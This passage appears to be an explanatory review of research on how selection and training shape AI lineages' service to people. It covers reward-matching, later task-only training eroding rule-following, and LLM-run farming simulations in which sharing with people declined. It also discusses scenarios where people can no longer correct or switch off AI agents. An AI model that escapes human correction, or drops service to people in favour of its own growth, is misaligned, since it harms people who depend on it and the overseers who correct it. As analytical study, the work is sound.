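In the earlier example, people are perfectly accurate and the lineage can restore a tenth as many copies as people can. Selection then favours a lineage in which about 40 percent of copies serve. If a self-directed copy does as much harm as a serving copy does good, people need at least half the copies to serve once AI vastly outnumbers them. Because 40 percent is too few, the human population shrinks towards zero even though the lineage keeps serving people. If a self-directed copy does only half as much harm, a third of the copies is enough and both populations grow.

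The result therefore depends on a ratio of harm to benefit that nobody has measured and that Lo and Zhao do not derive from a model of how people earn a living. If self-directed AI did not harm people, people would not need any service to survive.

If AI depends completely on people for repairs, people have some protection even when service is scarce. When the human population shrinks, people can repair fewer machines, so each failure destroys more machines. The harm to people then eases and their population recovers. This protection lasts only as long as serious failures keep happening.

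When AI can do some of its own repairs, luck can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations, a larger human population could repair more machines, which encouraged more service and helped the population grow further. In 52 percent of runs, people reached the point where this loop worked in their favor within ten human generations. AI suffered five failures during the first human generation in one run that went well, which held it back while the human population grew, compared with only one failure in a run that went badly.

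Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values, all without self-repair. Selection favoured enough service for people in only 2.4 percent of them. When people also gave rewards worth 20 percent of a self-directed copy's growth, the share rose to 36 percent. The ranges of values are guesses, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that restoration alone is a weak incentive unless several conditions are favourable at once.

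Selection can take a long time to reach these outcomes. In three simulated cases that began with strong human control, lineages typically took 600 to 2,200 generations after that control ended to come close to their long-run level of service, or 150 to 550 years at four generations a year. AI systems that learn could change much sooner. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, learning adapts a lineage faster than selection alone, and deliberate search adapts it faster still.

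### Matching what people reward

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies AI that learns from the people who decide which copies to keep. An agent often has to choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct, as when a user asks for a document that the assistant may not be allowed to share. In the paper's main example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent. Within a generation, the same choice is rewarded for every copy in the lineage. Copies that made that choice multiply, and the others leave no copies.

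A single copy is most likely to be rewarded if it always finishes the task, since it then succeeds 80 percent of the time. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule instead. Suppose a lineage starts with 100 copies, each rewarded copy leaves two, and eight of the next ten generations reward the task.

| Copies that finish the task | Copies that follow the rule | Size after ten generations |
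| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 0 percent | 0 |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 441 |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 687 |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 100 |

The lineage grows fastest when its copies choose each option as often as that option is rewarded, just as a gambler following the Kelly rule divides their money in proportion to the true probabilities. But each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

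This is good for the lineage but may not be good for people. Whenever the rule applies in a generation, 80 percent of the copies break it. People can do better by being consistent about what they reward. If they never reward finishing the task in a certain kind of situation, the fastest-growing lineage never finishes it in that kind of situation.

Matching also depends on all copies getting the same verdict. If each customer judged their own copy separately, a lineage would grow fastest by always finishing the task, because 80 percent of its copies would succeed in every generation. If all copies share a verdict in half of the generations and are judged separately in the rest, the lineage grows fastest when 88 percent of its copies finish the task.

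### How later training undoes it

An AI developer rarely knows in advance how often people will reward each choice, so Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that keeps count of past rewards. It starts with no preference and chooses the task about as often as the environment has rewarded that choice in similar situations. They call this process socialization when people supply the rewards.

Suppose people have rewarded an agent 100 times in some situation for following the rule and never for finishing the task. The agent now breaks the rule about one time in 100. Its developer then trains it further in a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it finished the task. After 12 rounds the agent breaks the rule 11 percent of the time, and someone who watched one decision per round would probably have seen a violation by then. After 100 rounds it breaks the rule half the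 time.

More experience with people delays the agent's first violation much less than it delays the point at which the agent breaks the rule half the time. After 1,000 lessons from people, the agent takes 1,000 rounds of task-only training to reach that point, but it will probably break the rule at least once within the first 37. An agent that gives extra weight to recent experience is much easier to corrupt. If each round moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest verdict, it breaks the rule at least half the time after seven rounds, however long people had trained it.

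Small neural networks behaved similarly. Brennan and colleagues gave them about 139 rounds of human-style rewards in each of 144 situations, then rewarded them only for the task. In situations where people had never rewarded rule-breaking, a network that kept retraining on its whole history broke rules 12 percent of the time after 21 of the new rounds per situation. Networks that trained only on each new observation broke rules in those situations more than 99 percent of the time after three or four rounds.

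Other networks learned to repeat whatever had earned them a reward. They moved towards always making the choice that usually won, rather than matching the frequencies. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, also favours actions that earn more reward. Ordinary training may therefore not produce the 80/20 division, which is a result about which lineages would outgrow others.

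### Agents that police one another

In both of these models, people decide which copies get help or continue. In Chassang's model, people write the agents' original principles, but after that nobody can switch an agent off or correct it. People supply nothing that the agents need and depend entirely on what the agents give them.

The agents need one another because half grow hops, half grow barley, and a farm can make beer only by trading with a farm of the other kind. Each farm then divides its beer between serving people and investing in expansion. Some farms close in every round, and the surviving farms take over their places in proportion to what they invested.

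Suppose most farms are altruists, which give half their beer to people and trade with anyone. A selfish newcomer gets as many trades as an altruist but invests all its beer, so it wins two new farms for every one an altruist wins, and altruism soon disappears.

The altruists could refuse to trade with selfish farms. This stops a selfish newcomer, but not a farm that shares its beer and has stopped checking its partners. While everyone shares, that farm does exactly as well as the others, so farms like it can become common. Selfish farms can then trade with them. A further rule against trading with farms that don't check has the same weakness, because a farm can drop that rule without doing any worse.

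Chassang's solution is a rule that requires farms to share and to trade only with farms that follow the whole rule. A farm that breaks either part loses its trading partners. Chassang proved that a population of these norm enforcers drives out any small group of newcomers. The proof assumes that farms can see each other's principles, as in earlier work on visible preferences.

The norm fails once selfish farms make up more than a third of the population. Norm enforcers who give away half their beer have only half left to invest, so selfish farms then grow faster. Norm enforcers starting from a minority would need to reach two thirds of the population. If farms switch type by chance, rarely and equally often in each direction, all farms in a population of ten share only about 0.2 percent of the time, and the figure is far lower in larger populations.

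Pragmatic enforcers follow the norm only when it is safe. In the version below, they trade with everybody and share nothing while they are a minority. Once they are a majority, they refuse to trade with selfish farms. They start sharing when they make up 85 percent of the population and give away half their beer once they reach 95 percent. The table shows average amounts per farm when each successful trade yields 1 unit of beer. Norm enforcers give people as much as they invest.

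| Selfish share of farms | Norm enforcer invests | Its selfish rival invests | Pragmatic enforcer invests | Its selfish rival invests | Pragmatic enforcer gives people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| 40 percent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 60 percent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A pragmatic enforcer never grows more slowly than its selfish rival. Chassang proved that, when changes of type are rare, the population consists only of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. But people get nothing whenever there are too few enforcers, and they could go hungry during those periods.

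### The farms in simulation

Chassang also ran the farming game with language models. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision. All the farms in a run began with the same constitution, a short list of principles in plain English. In each round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them. Each new farm inherited its parent's constitution, and agents revised their own after each round to record useful facts, such as which seeds grew best.

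Agents under the altruist constitution had instructions to return at least half their beer to people. The enforcer constitution added an instruction not to trade with farms that did not commit to giving at least 40 percent. The norm-enforcer constitution added a further instruction to reject partners who were not selective about their own partners. Chassang ran each version ten times.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer that went to people | Total beer for people | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
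| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | 13.9 percent | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99 percent |
| Enforcer | 21.6 percent | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92 percent |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7 percent | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76 percent |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0 percent | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77 percent |

Norm enforcers gave people a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but they turned down so many trades that the total was smaller, and people ended up with about the same amount of beer. Pragmatic enforcers gave people about a quarter more than either of the other two types, although the evidence for that difference is modest (p ≈ 0.05). A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking.

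Sharing declined under every constitution. By the last 20 rounds, farms in runs that began with altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers gave people only about 6 percent of their beer. Pragmatic enforcers gave more throughout, but their sharing also fell. At the end, many constitutions still mentioned people, but in weaker or more conditional terms. Many farms kept refusing trades after they had largely stopped sharing.

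Competition may not be the main cause of the decline. In each round, the simulation had a 25 percent chance of overwriting one of the ten principle slots in each farm's constitution. At that rate, a given principle survives 100 rounds in only about 8 percent of family lines, even if it doesn't put farms at a competitive disadvantage. Every run combines this rewriting with selection, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The longer constitutions also mention sharing in several principles, which may have helped them keep it longer.

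The pragmatic constitution in the simulation was also more generous than the one in the theorem. It told agents to give 30 percent even after trading with a farm that made no commitment to people. Agents relaxed their trading rules when the average share going to people fell below 40 percent, a figure the other agents did not get. The results are therefore encouraging for conditional enforcement in general, but the simulation doesn't test the exact rule Chassang proved stable.

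The hardest assumption to meet outside the simulation is that trading partners can read each other's constitutions and rely on them. A company can publish its agents' principles, but Chassang notes that checking whether those principles guide every decision might expose trade secrets. He suggests that agents could judge partners by their past choices instead. In the farming game, they could look at how much beer a farm gave people last year.

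### Who pays, and what if AI no longer needs people?

| Model | Who pays to reward service | If AI no longer needs people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lo and Zhao | People who check, repair and reward AI systems | Service disappears once self-repair passes the limit, unless people pay its full cost in ordinary times |
| Brennan and colleagues | Whoever evaluates the copies and keeps the ones that behave well | Good conduct fades if rewards come to depend only on finished tasks |
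| Chassang | AI agents, by giving up profitable trades | Agents may keep sharing, because people already supply nothing in the model |

People can pay for service only if they have something to pay with. Mohseni works out how long they can rely on having enough if AI does not care about them. Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. A deal that gives them a fifth leaves AI with four fifths, so AI gains from the deal only if it would produce less than four fifths as much alone. Once AI can produce just as much without people, they can keep their fifth only if a breakdown in relations would reduce AI's output by more than a fifth. As AI's output grows, people would have to be able to do more damage to keep that share.

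Chassang's agents avoid this problem because the threat comes from other agents. A selfish farm among norm enforcers loses nearly all its trade, whether or not people could harm it. But the threat works only while agents need to trade with one another. A company that owned both hops and barley farms could ignore the boycott, and Chassang concedes that the approach fails if production becomes highly concentrated.

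The proof that the agents' rule is stable also doesn't depend on the rule benefiting people. It would hold equally well if agents used the same boycott to make one another spend half their beer on paperclips. Chassang proved that a population of purely selfish agents can resist small groups of newcomers too. What people receive would therefore depend heavily on which rule most agents already followed when people lost control of them.
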